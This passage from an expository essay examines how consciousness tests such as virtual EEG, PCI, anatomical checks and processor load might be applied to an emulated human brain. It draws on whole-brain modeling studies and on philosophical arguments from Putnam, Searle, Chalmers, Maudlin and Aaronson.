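| Reasoning (Locke and Warren) | A passed command test, which shows that she understood a simple instruction | Solutions to problems that are new to her |
| Self-motivated activity (Warren) | Deliberate effort when someone asks for it | Choices that nobody prompted |
| Communication (Warren) | A way to answer yes or no | Messages on many different subjects |
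| A concept of herself over time (Locke and Warren) | Nothing direct | Memories of her own life and thoughts about her future |

A brain scanner can help with the lower rows if the patient uses it to answer questions. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported on a man with a vegetative diagnosis who did this using Owen's two imagery tasks, imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other. He correctly answered five of six yes-or-no questions about his life, including one about his father's name. The brain activity showed that he was giving an answer. His answers were evidence that he remembered his family because they were true, and they would have been equally good evidence if he had tapped them out with a finger.

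Remembering a father's name falls short of the self-concept that Locke required. To test for that, the examiner would have to ask about the patient's past and future, for example whether she remembers the accident as something that happened to her, or what she wants for herself next year. Because she can answer only yes or no, and every few answers require a scanner session, that conversation could take months.

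## Giving an emulated brain an EEG and an anatomy

The woman's upload has no head to put electrodes on, and its emulated neurons produce no current for electrodes to detect. Electrodes attached to the computer would pick up hum from the power supply and interference from the chips, as they would with any other program. The examiner therefore has to calculate a virtual EEG, which is what electrodes would record if the emulated brain were a living brain inside a head.

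### From simulated currents to scalp voltages

Researchers call this calculation a forward model, because it starts from the cause, currents in the brain, and works out the effect, voltages on the scalp. It takes one line:

v = L · s + n

Here, s lists the current in each patch of cortex at one moment, and v lists the voltage at each electrode. The matrix L, called the lead field, gives the voltage that one unit of current in each patch would produce at each electrode. The voltage at each electrode is the sum of the contributions from all the patches, plus noise, n, from muscles, eyes and equipment.

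A noise-free example has two patches of cortex, A and B, and two electrodes. Electrode 1 is midway between the patches, and each patch adds 2 microvolts there per unit of current. Electrode 2 is closer to A, so A adds 3 microvolts there and B adds only 1.

| Currents | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both at +1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| A at +1, B at −1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

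The patches are equally active in both rows. Both electrodes read 4 microvolts when the patches act in step, but electrode 1 reads 0 and electrode 2 reads 2 microvolts when they oppose each other. Signals cancel in the same way when two patches on opposite walls of a fold in the cortex are active together, because their dipoles point in opposite directions.

The examiner needs a simulated head to fill in L. In *COALIA*, Bensaid, Modolo and colleagues (2019) built one from a standard template brain inside a skull and a scalp, and gave the skull about one-fortieth of the conductivity of the other two layers. They calculated the voltage that a current at each of 15,000 points on the cortex would produce at 257 electrodes, then added up the voltages from the points in each of 66 regions. They left out the noise term, so their simulated EEG has no artifacts from blinking or jaw clenching.

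Technicians would want to model the woman's own skull for her upload, but they removed her brain from it before slicing. Unless someone scanned her head earlier, they will have to use a template skull. If they get the skull's conductivity wrong, the virtual EEG will be too large or too small. That would spoil a comparison with the size of her old brain waves, but it would matter less for PCI, which compares the response to a pulse with the background.

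A more awkward gap arises if the upload consists of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no dipoles. Unlike a pyramidal cell, such a neuron has one voltage and no spatial extent, so modelers have to add a rule that converts its incoming signals into a dipole. Models of whole brain regions need such a rule too, and Bensaid and colleagues based theirs on the summed synaptic potentials of each region's pyramidal cells. *Mean-field based framework for forward modeling of LFP and MEG signals* calculates electric and magnetic fields from region-level equations and checks the results against networks of simulated neurons. A more detailed emulation that divided each cell's branches into compartments could supply the dipoles directly.

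The examiner can look up the currents, s, in the program's data, while a doctor knows only the voltages, v, and has to estimate s. Suppose a third patch, C, adds 2 microvolts at each electrode per unit of current. If C is at +2 and the others are silent, both electrodes read 4 microvolts, as they did when A and B were active together. The doctor can't tell these cases apart, but the examiner can. She should still estimate the currents from the voltages at least once, because researchers set PCI's human cut-off of 0.31 using estimated currents, and the exact ones might give a different score.

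### Running the tests

With a simulated head in place, the examiner could put the upload through much the same sequence as a patient.

1. She lets the upload rest, first with its virtual eyes closed and then with them open, and calculates the EEG. This assumes that the head model is accurate and that a virtual body is sending the brain the signals that a resting body normally sends.
2. She simulates a magnetic pulse over one part of the cortex and repeats it about 200 times. This assumes that she knows which cells a real pulse would excite.
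3. She averages the responses and calculates PCI. This assumes that the virtual EEG has a realistic amount of noise. In a recording that is too clean, even a tiny response would count.
4. She plays a recorded voice to the virtual ears, asking the upload to keep opening and closing its right hand and later to stop, and looks for a matching change in the EEG. This assumes that the ears work, that the upload understands the language and that it is willing to cooperate.
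5. She compares the results with the donor's medical records. This assumes that somebody made the recordings while the donor was alive and well, and that the technicians didn't use them to adjust the upload.

The second step is harder than it sounds. A real pulse lasts about a tenth of a millisecond and probably makes nerve fibers fire where they bend. Bensaid and colleagues' model advances in one-millisecond steps, so they replaced the pulse with a 5-millisecond burst of incoming signals to every type of cell in the right motor cortex. An emulation with individual nerve fibers would let technicians calculate the electric field along each fiber, but it would need far more computation.

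The examiner also has to match the timing of the test to the emulated brain's speed. Two hundred pulses given two seconds apart take less than seven minutes in a patient, but they would take more than 13 hours in an upload running at 1/120th of natural speed. She would have to slow the spoken command by the same factor, because otherwise two seconds of speech would reach the upload as a click lasting a sixtieth of a second.

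In return, the examiner can run a control experiment that is impossible with a living patient. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a pulse and once without, so any difference came from the pulse. The examiner could do the same by saving the upload's state just before a pulse, then restarting from it without the pulse. If the upload is conscious, it will live through those seconds twice, and she should weigh that before repeating the procedure 200 times.

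A failed command test would be even harder to interpret than it is in a patient, because the fault could lie anywhere between the sound file and the simulated muscles. But the examiner can follow the signal. If the simulated auditory nerve fires and the auditory cortex stays quiet, she knows roughly where to look.

### Simulated brains that look awake

Nobody can run the whole sequence yet, because there is no upload to run it on. But researchers have been simulating the brain rhythms of wakefulness, deep sleep and anesthesia for years, and *Computational Models in Electroencephalography* lists many of their attempts. Some groups have now also calculated PCI from whole-brain models. These models are much cruder than an emulation, since they divide the brain into regions or smaller patches and use a few equations to describe the average activity of each one.

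Bensaid and colleagues modeled the cortex as 66 populations of neurons and the thalamus as one, using 1,060 equations. To simulate sleep, they strengthened the connections between thalamus and cortex and weakened those between cortical regions. The awake setting produced an ordinary-looking waking EEG with somewhat too many fast waves. The sleep setting produced delta waves at 3.8 cycles a second, compared with about 2 in a human sleeper.

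They then simulated the pulse. At the awake setting, activity spread from the right motor cortex to several other regions, including some in the opposite hemisphere. It spread in much the same order as in a human volunteer but died away sooner. At the sleep setting, it stayed where it began. PCI was 0.52 awake and 0.19 asleep, and the human values they quote are 0.51 and 0.23. A desktop computer produced 60 seconds of this EEG in 49 seconds.

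The match is less impressive than it looks because the human values are the same as those Casali and colleagues reported for a single volunteer, and the two teams calculated PCI differently. Bensaid and colleagues counted the strongest 20% of values as active, whatever their size, rather than testing each value against the background. A fifth of the table would therefore have been marked active even if the pulse had no effect.

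*A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (Goldman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) connected 68 simulated regions of cortex and switched them between wake and sleep by changing only one number, the strength of the neurons' adaptation. Adaptation is a neuron's tendency to fire less after it has been active for a while. The choice has a biological basis, because acetylcholine and similar chemicals reduce adaptation in an awake brain. With no adaptation, the regions fired irregularly and the strongest rhythm was near 10 cycles a second, in the alpha range. At 60 picoamps, the regions fell silent and became active together in slow waves. PCI dropped sharply between 40 and 60 picoamps.

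*Characterizing sleep stages through the complexity--weighted-entropy plane in human intracranial data* (2025) also varies adaptation in a 68-region model, from 40 to 95 picoamps, and compares the output with recordings from inside human brains. The paper treats the setting as a scale from wake-like to sleep-like activity, without claiming that any particular value corresponds to a stage of sleep.

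*Spatiotemporal brain complexity* modeled the brain as 84 regions with two equations each and varied the strength of all the long-distance connections at once. The regions had little effect on one another when the connections were too weak, and locked into one stable pattern when they were too strong. A pulse added the most complexity when the connection strength was between these extremes.

*Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025) used a finer map, with 998 patches of cortex and three equations for each. The team ran the same wiring with two sets of parameters. With the default set, the strongest rhythm was 21.6 cycles a second, well above the alpha range, and responses to a pulse were relatively simple. The tuned set produced complex, widespread responses and an alpha rhythm of 11.7 cycles a second. But the team got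 that rhythm into the alpha range by slowing the model's clock to 0.6 of its earlier rate. At the earlier rate, it would have been about 19.5 cycles a second.

There is nothing wrong with tuning a model like this, and Gaglioti and colleagues present it as a first step, before fitting the model to a particular person and testing it on independent recordings. But an alpha rhythm isn't evidence that a model is right if the modelers chose its settings to produce one. Likewise, if technicians adjust the woman's upload until its EEG resembles her old recordings, the examiner can't use those recordings to test it, so somebody should withhold a few recordings from the technicians.

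### Models fitted to brain scans

Some researchers have begun to fit models to individual people. For *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025), Stikvoort, Pérez-Ordoyo and colleagues built 90-region models from two sets of fMRI recordings. One set covered 13 healthy controls, 11 minimally conscious patients and 10 patients in a vegetative state, and the other covered 18 people, both awake and in deep sleep. Each model started with the average wiring of a healthy group, and a program adjusted the connections until the simulated activity varied from moment to moment much as the person's own had. The team then disturbed one region at a time and calculated a version of PCI designed for fMRI.

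The whole-brain studies all report something like PCI, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Study | What the score is based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bensaid and colleagues | Currents worked back from the virtual EEG | 0.52 awake, 0.19 asleep |
| Goldman and colleagues | Firing rates of the regions | Higher at wake-like settings than at sleep-like ones |
| *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* | Firing rates over 10 seconds, relative to the same run without a pulse | Up to about 5 |
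| Stikvoort and colleagues | Simulated activity fitted to fMRI | Average of 173 awake and 131 in deep sleep; 130 for controls, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for vegetative patients |

The human cut-off of 0.31 can't be applied to scores of 5 or 173. Even the two datasets in the last row would need different cut-offs, because models of healthy, awake controls averaged 130 in one and models of people in deep sleep averaged 131 in the other. The patient groups also overlap heavily. The significance tests appear to count all 90 simulated pulses for each person as separate results, which would overstate the certainty of the differences, since each group has only a dozen or so people. The averages fall in the expected order, but the method is far from able to classify an individual.

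In *Individualised electrophysiological neural field models for the assessment of thalamocortical function*, Lín, Tewarie and colleagues (2026) apply individual models to patients with disorders of consciousness at several centers.

The Fudan simulation is the largest fitted to brain scans. The team based its wiring on a researcher's MRI scan and adjusted the model to make its simulated blood-oxygen signal resemble his. But each point in an fMRI image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a vast number of different circuits would fit his scans equally well. Making the model bigger doesn't recover the details the scanner missed, including whatever in his synapses makes up his memories.

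### What a waking signal leaves out

A system can therefore have a waking EEG and a waking PCI without containing any neurons or memories. Bensaid and colleagues' model would do reasonably well on the first three steps of the examiner's protocol but fail the fourth, the command test, because it cannot hear and nothing in its 1,060 equations stores the meaning of a word. If an upload gets the same results, the examiner has little reason to think that it is more than a model of the same kind.

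Complex responses don't require a whole brain. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman et al., 2025) describes slices of living cortex that produce slow waves in a dish. When researchers add chemicals that promote wakefulness, irregular activity replaces the waves and the slice responds to an electrical pulse in a more complex way. A slice simulated as a 50 by 50 grid of neurons reproduces the effect.

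A model can also resemble a sleeping brain on one measure and differ from it on another. In the kind of model that Goldman and colleagues built, the average correlation between brain regions rises as the model moves toward sleep. *High-Density Exploration of Activity States in a Multi-Area Brain Model* reports that in human fMRI recordings this correlation falls as people fall asleep. The difference may arise because fMRI tracks much slower changes than the model does, but nobody has settled this.

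### The virtual connectome and the machine's wiring

A doctor checks a brain scan to see whether the brainstem, thalamus and cortex are intact. An examiner can look for the same structures in an upload's data, which would catch some models that look awake on an EEG. Goldman and colleagues' model contains only cortex. Bensaid and colleagues include a thalamus but no brainstem, and they set the level of wakefulness by hand. An adult with either anatomy would be dead or in a coma.

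In a real upload, technicians could also compare the virtual connectome with the images it came from. Suppose they identify 1,000 randomly chosen synapses by eye and find that the software missed 20. The error rate is then about 2%, give or take one percentage point. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the upload lacks about two trillion.

Whether that matters depends partly on where the missing synapses are. Linssen and Koene note that even rare errors may have a significant combined effect, depending on how they are distributed and how robustly the brain stores information. Two trillion losses scattered evenly might do little harm, but the same number concentrated in a few badly imaged regions could remove an entire ability. The EEG might not reveal the damage, since a person with profound amnesia can have a normal waking EEG. Even a perfect match with the images doesn't guarantee a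 match with the living brain, because the tissue may have deteriorated before preservation.

An emulated brain can also lose its shape more easily than a living brain can. The program needs data on which neurons connect and how long a signal takes to travel between them. Once technicians have calculated those delays, they could delete every neuron's position and a simple emulation would run exactly as before. It would still have a wiring diagram, but no left or right hemisphere and no folds. Nobody could calculate its EEG either, because the lead field depends on where each source is and which way it points.

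None of this anatomy exists in the physical layout of the host computer. Two neurons that touch in the emulated brain may have their data on chips at opposite ends of the room. The same processor circuit may update a neuron in the visual cortex and then one in the brainstem. A pathologist who dissected the machine would find the same rows of identical components as in a machine that predicted the weather.

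Some specialized computers, called neuromorphic, give each simulated neuron its own circuit, so their layout could resemble a brain's a little more closely. But engineers still arrange the circuits to suit the chip, and many connections exist only as addresses in memory. The anatomical test therefore applies to the virtual brain. Every upload would fail if the test were applied to the hardware, however well technicians had copied the donor.

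### A connectome that nobody runs

Suppose the laboratory finishes tracing the woman's brain but runs out of money before starting the emulation, so the connectome is only stored on a disk. The connectome would pass the anatomical check as well as a running upload would, since the check only compares the data with the images. A printout of the same data would also pass, and hardly anyone would think a printout has experiences.

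The unused connectome has no EEG, not even a flat one, because a flat EEG records a period when the voltage barely changes, and no time has passed for this brain. The Harvard committee's ten minutes of electrical silence would have to be ten minutes on the emulated clock. A paused upload is slightly different because its data include the currents at the moment it stopped. The examiner could calculate one set of scalp voltages from those currents, but she would need many more sets, from successive moments, to find a rhythm.

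This evidence doesn't show that the stored brain is dead, because death under the American statute requires an irreversible loss of function, and someone could start the program next week. At most, the connectome is evidence of a capacity, like the anatomy of a patient under anesthetic. It is weaker evidence than that anatomy, because the patient's brain already has everything it needs to work once the drug wears off, whereas someone still has to choose how each emulated neuron behaves. Gaglioti and colleagues ran a single connectome with two sets of parameters and got two very different patterns of activity, so even a complete map of the woman's connections wouldn't determine what her upload would do.

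### Finding faults

The tests are much more useful for checking whether the emulation works properly. For instance, the program updates the neurons in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene warn that overly long steps can make simulated neurons fire together when they shouldn't. In a virtual EEG, this could appear as large, regular waves. The technicians can halve the time step and run the upload again, which takes about twice as much computation. If the waves shrink, the long time steps caused them.

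PCI can reveal mistakes in the balance between excitation and inhibition. In the simulated slice that Destexhe and colleagues describe, weakening fast inhibition made the neurons fire together too much, and strengthening it stopped the response from spreading. Both changes made the response less complex, and complexity was highest when inhibition was near its natural strength. An upload with a low PCI might therefore have too little inhibition or too much, and the examiner would have to look at the response itself to tell which. Software that predicts transmitters from images, as was done for the fly, could easily cause such an error.

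The examiner should also run the tests on a copy of the upload with scrambled wiring. When Goldman and colleagues shuffled the connections in their model, it lost one feature of its slow waves, an especially consistent timing between regions about 65 millimeters apart. But they acknowledge that many of their other results could arise with different wiring. If the upload's alpha rhythm and PCI survive scrambling, they provide no evidence that technicians copied the woman's connections correctly. (Even a scrambled upload might have experiences, and they might be unpleasant, so a short run would be wise.)

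Suppose that half of all new uploads have a serious fault, and that 95% of sound uploads and 40% of faulty ones pass the first three steps of the protocol. These figures are invented, but technicians could measure the real ones by deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the tests catch. With the invented figures, a failed test raises the probability of a fault from 50% to about 92%, while a pass lowers it to about 30%.

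No comparable experiment is possible for consciousness. Technicians know which faults they put into a program, but they can't add or remove experience and then check whether PCI registers the change. If a woman scored 0.5 when she was awake and her upload scores low, engineers have good reason to look for a fault in the emulation. A score of 0.5 shows that the upload responds to a pulse much as she did, but a model with 67 populations of neurons can do nearly the same.

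## Why the computer's activity does not reveal the upload's mental state

Calculating a virtual EEG takes a head model and full access to the program's data. Processor load is much easier to get, since the operator of any large computer can readily check it. But a sudden jump in load would give the laboratory very little reason to think that the upload had woken up.

### What processor load measures

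Brette, Rudolph and colleagues (2007), in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, worked out how many operations a simulated network needs. A clock-driven simulator updates every neuron at every tick of simulated time and then delivers any spikes. For one simulated second, the cost is

c_U × N / dt + c_P × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, dt is the length of a tick in seconds, F is the average number of times a neuron fires per second, and p is the number of synapses per neuron. c_U is the computation needed to update one neuron once, and c_P is the computation needed to deliver one spike to one synapse.

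An event-driven simulator leaves a neuron alone until it fires or receives a spike. Brette and colleagues put its cost at

(c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

The extra terms are c_S, the computation needed to work out when a neuron will next fire, and c_Q, the computation needed to keep the queue of upcoming events in order.

For example, a simulated network might have one million neurons with 1,000 synapses each and run in time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, where each unit of work takes one operation.

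| Average firing | Clock-driven, billions of operations | Event-driven, billions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 |
| 1 spike per second (1 Hz) | 10 + 1 = 11 | 3 |
| 5 Hz | 10 + 5 = 15 | 15 |

The clock-driven simulator does 10 billion operations per simulated second even when no neurons are firing. A fivefold increase in firing raises its load from 11 to 15 billion operations, or 36%. An examiner who saw only a load of 10 billion couldn't tell whether it came from a silent network on a clock-driven simulator or one firing at about 3.3 Hz on an event-driven simulator.

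Assuming that an update and a delivery take equal computation also overstates how much the computer's load varies with the upload's activity. Brette and colleagues say that an update typically takes much more computation than a delivery. If it takes ten times as much, the clock-driven totals become 100, 101 and 105 billion, and the difference between silence and 5 Hz shrinks to 5%. The modelers' choices affect the load more than that, since halving the time step for accuracy would roughly double the load without changing what the upload was doing.

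On an event-driven simulator, the computing load does follow the neurons' firing, but the amount of computation per spike depends on the software. *SparseProp* (2023) describes an efficient simulator of this kind, which keeps the neurons sorted so that it can quickly find the next one to fire. It gives the computation per spike as roughly the number of synapses the spike reaches times the logarithm of the number of neurons. The same spike therefore takes about twice as much computation in a network of a million neurons as in a network of a thousand, because there are more neurons to keep sorted. Event-driven simulators also need a formula that gives a neuron's state at any future moment. The usual equations for ion channels have no such formula, so a detailed upload would probably run on a clock-driven simulator.

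Even a perfect estimate of average firing would miss the synchrony that an EEG depends on. Brette and colleagues simulated a network of 225 neurons and found that changing the time step or simulation method could delay, cancel or create a moment when most of the cells fired together. Average firing rates are much less sensitive to such changes.

### Firing in sleep, waking and seizures

Even if the examiner ignores the computer's load and reads the true firing rate from the program's data, she can't use that rate to measure consciousness.

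One result makes it look as though she could. Under propofol, human cortical firing has dropped by more than 80%, according to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*. But the same review cites a 2016 study that found no significant difference in cortical firing between sleep and waking. It also gives typical averages of anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4 Hz, and some studies report 4 to 7 Hz, largely because researchers detect and sort spikes differently. A rate of 1 Hz means little without knowing what is normal for that brain and that method of counting. (In the example network, a fall from 1 Hz to 0.2 Hz would reduce the clock-driven load by 7%. Lengthening the time step by a tenth would reduce it by more.)

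The answer also depends on which brain region she looks at. Miyawaki, Watson and Diba (2019), in *Neuronal firing rates diverge during REM and homogenize during non-REM*, sorted rat neurons into five groups by how often they fired and followed them from non-REM into REM sleep. In the frontal cortex, firing rose in every group, by 25 to 54%. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, it rose only in the group that fired most and fell in the other four, by as much as 42% in the group that fired least. An average over both regions could therefore rise or fall.

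Cortical neurons typically fire more in waking and REM sleep than in non-REM sleep. However, *Effects of Aging on Cortical Neural Dynamics and Local Sleep Homeostasis* notes that this isn't always so and that individual neurons in mice vary widely in their behavior.

Neural activity seems to fall during an absence seizure, although people usually think of a seizure as a surge of activity. McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, trained rats with this form of epilepsy to lick for sugar water when they heard a tone. The rats responded to 88% of tones between seizures and 0.4% during them, while overall firing in the cortex and thalamus fell and became more rhythmic. Meyer, Maheshwari and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous suppression of visual cortex during absence seizures in stargazer mice*, found that about 80% of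 neurons in the visual cortex became less active. They also found surprisingly little synchrony among these neurons, so we can't assume that activity is rhythmic and synchronized in every region.

These experiments measured responses, and a rat that doesn't lick might still be experiencing something. In an easier task, the rats kept licking during about 5% of seizures. But nobody could have predicted the loss of responses from the amount of firing alone, because similar changes in firing occur in animals that are merely asleep.

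### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The examiner might hope to learn what the host computer was doing by recording every transistor and applying the usual methods of neuroscience. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on a chip that engineers already understood completely.

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and its near twin from the Atari game console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections, which gave them, in effect, its connectome. They had used it to build a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treated the three games as three behaviors, and analyzed the recordings as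 they would recordings from a brain.

They began by removing one transistor at a time, as a neurologist might study the effects of small lesions. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, because that game needed a step at startup that the others didn't. Transistors carry out small steps in arithmetic and control, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them was specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

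The other methods were about as misleading. A few transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to certain images, although none of those transistors was directly related to brightness. Granger causality, a statistical method for tracing influence between regions, found some real connections and missed others. It detected that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is using, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

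The result that matters most to the examiner came from averaging the switching within small areas of the chip as it loaded *Donkey Kong*. The averages looked quite like brain signals, with rhythms that varied from region to region and power that fell with frequency roughly as it does in a brain. Jonas and Kording knew that these rhythms were by-products of the chip's operation and revealed little about how it processed information. So if the examiner put electrodes on the host computer and recorded something like alpha waves, she would learn nothing about the upload.

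Jonas and Kording acknowledged the limits of the comparison. A 6502 is deterministic and has one type of transistor, whereas a brain is noisy and has hundreds of types of neurons. They tested only standard methods, and they used only the first moments of three games because the simulation was too slow to play them. Better experiments, such as making the chip repeat a single sum, might have revealed more. The study was also about how a chip processes information and did not address consciousness.

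The examiner's task is harder than Jonas and Kording's. They were looking for registers and adders that are physically laid out on the chip, while she is looking for a brain that has no fixed place on the hardware. The hobbyists' wiring diagram was also good enough to run the games perfectly without explaining how the chip worked, which suggests that technicians could produce a working upload that nobody knew how to interpret.

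### What the numbers stand for

A recording of the host computer's activity reveals the state of the simulated brain only to someone who knows how to translate it. For example, the bits 10111111 in one memory location represent 191 as an ordinary binary number, but −65 in the format that most computers use for positive and negative integers. The −65 could be the voltage of a resting neuron in millivolts, or the temperature of the upper atmosphere in a weather model.

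The examiner therefore needs a mapping that tells her where each neuron's data are, what format the numbers have and what they measure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) calls this relation external simulation and emphasizes that it depends on an observer's conventions. Technicians would normally have written the mapping down. If they hadn't, she could recover much of it from the program. The instructions that add two numbers show which format the program uses, and values that reset after crossing a threshold would suggest that the program simulates neurons rather than weather.

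In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered a brain simulation that runs under homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An observer couldn't recover the mapping in this case.

A toy version uses only the last two digits of each number. A neuron's voltage is 30 units above rest, and a signal will add 12. The owner hides the 30 by adding a secret 58 to get 88, and hides the 12 by adding a secret 71 to get 83. The computer adds 88 and 83 to get 171 and keeps the 71. The owner then adds the two secrets to get 129, keeps the 29, and subtracts it from the computer's 71. This gives 42, the correct new voltage, although the computer never held 30, 12 or 42.

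The toy scheme can only add. In 2009 Craig Gentry described the first scheme that can both add and multiply encrypted numbers without limit, which is enough to run any program for a fixed number of steps. Running a brain this way would be extremely slow, but nothing in principle rules it out.

Encrypting the simulation would make processor load useless as evidence of the upload's mental state. The simulator couldn't check whether a neuron had fired and skip the synapses of a silent one, because skipping would reveal which neurons were silent. It would have to process every synapse at every step, multiplying the synapse's strength by an encrypted 1 if the neuron had fired or an encrypted 0 if it hadn't. The million-neuron network would need 10 billion neuron updates and 10 trillion synapse operations for each simulated second, whether it was silent or having a seizure.

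Without the key, the numbers in memory would look random. The examiner might still recognize the program as a neuron simulator, because ordinary homomorphic encryption hides the data but not the instructions. The operators could also hide the instructions by treating the program as data and running it on an encrypted general-purpose interpreter. The examiner would then have no practical way to tell an upload from another encrypted program, such as a weather simulation.

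Suppose somebody destroys the only key while the program is running. If the upload was conscious a moment before, it is hard to see why losing a piece of information in another building should end its experiences. A functionalist will probably say that the upload is still conscious but that nobody can ever find out. A skeptic may see this as a good reason to doubt that such a computation was ever enough for a mind.

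### Can a rock run the upload?

If a jumble of numbers can be a brain under the right key, can a rock be one too? The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

In his construction, a simulated neuron rests for two moments, fires, and rests again, while tiny physical changes take a rock through four different states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define "resting" as being in r1, r2 or r4, and "firing" as being in r3, the rock goes through the neuron's whole sequence. The same method works for a brain of 86 billion neurons, because the definition only has to pair each moment of the brain's history with a moment of the rock's. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have the dead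 woman's mind and every other person's too.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an old word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall had the same structure as the program. While Putnam was attacking functionalism, which he had helped to invent, Searle was attacking the idea that computation is a physical property. He thought something counts as a computer only when someone interprets it as one.

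David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that both arguments rely on far too weak an idea of implementation. A neuron that rests, rests, fires and rests would have done something else if it had received a stronger signal. Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually passes through. If someone warms the rock at the second moment, it enters a state outside the mapping, and nothing makes that state correspond to an early spike. Chalmers said that in a real implementation, the transitions have to hold for all the states and inputs the program allows, including those that never occur.

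Chalmers found that even this condition wasn't quite enough, because an object that contains something like a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any automaton with no inputs. A person can treat each combination of time and dial setting as a separate state. He therefore also required the automaton's parts to correspond to separate parts of the object. Unlike the rock, the upload has separate numbers in memory for each neuron, and changing one neuron's numbers changes its neighbors' numbers by the amounts that the program specifies.

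Kanai and Ma accept this kind of requirement and add that the states must be real divisions in the system's workings, not groupings an observer chose. Searle had allowed that a stricter definition of computation might stop his wall from counting as running WordStar. He thought the deeper problem was that no physical fact could make a system a computer without an interpreter. Chalmers's reply answers the rock example but doesn't settle whether Searle was right about this.

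The encrypted upload passes Chalmers's test, because someone with the key could change a hidden voltage and find that its hidden neighbors changed correctly. A short key, fixed in advance, would also translate every future state, whereas Putnam's mapping needs a new line for each moment, written after someone has worked out what the brain does. Aaronson made a related point in a 2011 essay about the claim that a waterfall can play chess. He argued that the waterfall contributes nothing if finding the moves in the water takes as much work as playing chess without it.

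### Replaying a recording

A recording of the upload is much harder to dismiss than a rock, because it needs no strange mapping. Suppose the laboratory runs the upload for a minute and saves every neuron's voltage at every step. For the million-neuron network, that takes 80 gigabytes per simulated second at 64 bits a number. A simple program then copies the saved numbers back into the same memory locations in the same order. It writes 10 billion numbers per simulated second, as many as the clock-driven simulator would update, but does none of the neural calculations.

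A virtual EEG of the replay would be identical to the original's. If the recording included the 200 magnetic pulses, PCI would be identical too. No test that only observes activity can therefore distinguish the replay from the original.

Kanai and Ma show what is missing with a small machine that has two internal switches, x and y, and one input, each either 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1. The output is x. The runs below start with both switches at 0.

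| Machine | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 |
| Replay of that run | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 |
| Live, with one input changed | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Replay, with one input changed | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 |

The replay does not respond to the change. Likewise, a replayed upload would not respond to a new pulse, or to a question that nobody asked during the original minute. By Chalmers's standard, the replayed upload doesn't implement the brain, and most functionalists would say that it isn't conscious, or at least that its current activity doesn't make it conscious.

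Tim Maudlin argued in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) that this verdict creates a problem for functionalists. He imagined a machine called Olympia, in which an arm moves along a row of water troughs and fills or empties them in a preset order. The troughs go through the states that a full computer would go through for one particular input, so Olympia is a kind of replay. Maudlin then attached spare copies of the full computer, each ready to take over if a trough wasn't in the expected state. With the spares attached, the machine would respond correctly to any input, but none of them moves when it receives the expected one.

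If the spares are then jammed, the machine can no longer respond to other inputs, so it has stopped implementing the program, and a functionalist should say that any consciousness has gone. But the machine's actual activity is the same as before. Maudlin concluded that a person can't consistently believe both that consciousness is a matter of running a program and that it depends only on a system's physical activity at the time.

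A functionalist can give up the second belief, because what a brain would do is a fact about the brain as it is now, just as glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This position is consistent, but it means that jamming an idle machine could remove a mind, which is hard to believe.

Kanai and Ma answer that a part counts only if it helps to produce what the system is actually doing. The switches in their live machine pass this test because the machine reads and writes them at every step. Olympia's spares fail it, so on their view Olympia doesn't qualify, whether or not anyone jams the spares. This is probably the best answer available, but it causes a problem for emulations. A clock-driven simulator updates a silent neuron at every tick, while an event-driven simulator may not touch that neuron's data for a simulated minute. Taken strictly, the rule could make the neuron part of the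 upload's mind on one simulator and an idle spare on the other, although the emulated brain does the same thing on both. Kanai and Ma could reply that a silent neuron still contributes by not firing, but then they would have to explain why a spare computer doesn't contribute by not taking over.

Olympia is also a practical problem for the examiner. Suppose the machine is playing a recording, with a live emulation on standby. When the examiner sends in a new pulse, the emulation takes over and the upload responds perfectly. The response shows that the machine can run the emulation, but her test may have started it. To learn what the machine was doing before the test, she has to read the program.

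### Decoding what an upload is thinking

Someone running an emulation can see every simulated spike, which no neuroscientist can do in a living human brain. But they still can't look up what the upload is thinking, because the spikes aren't labeled with the thoughts they correspond to.
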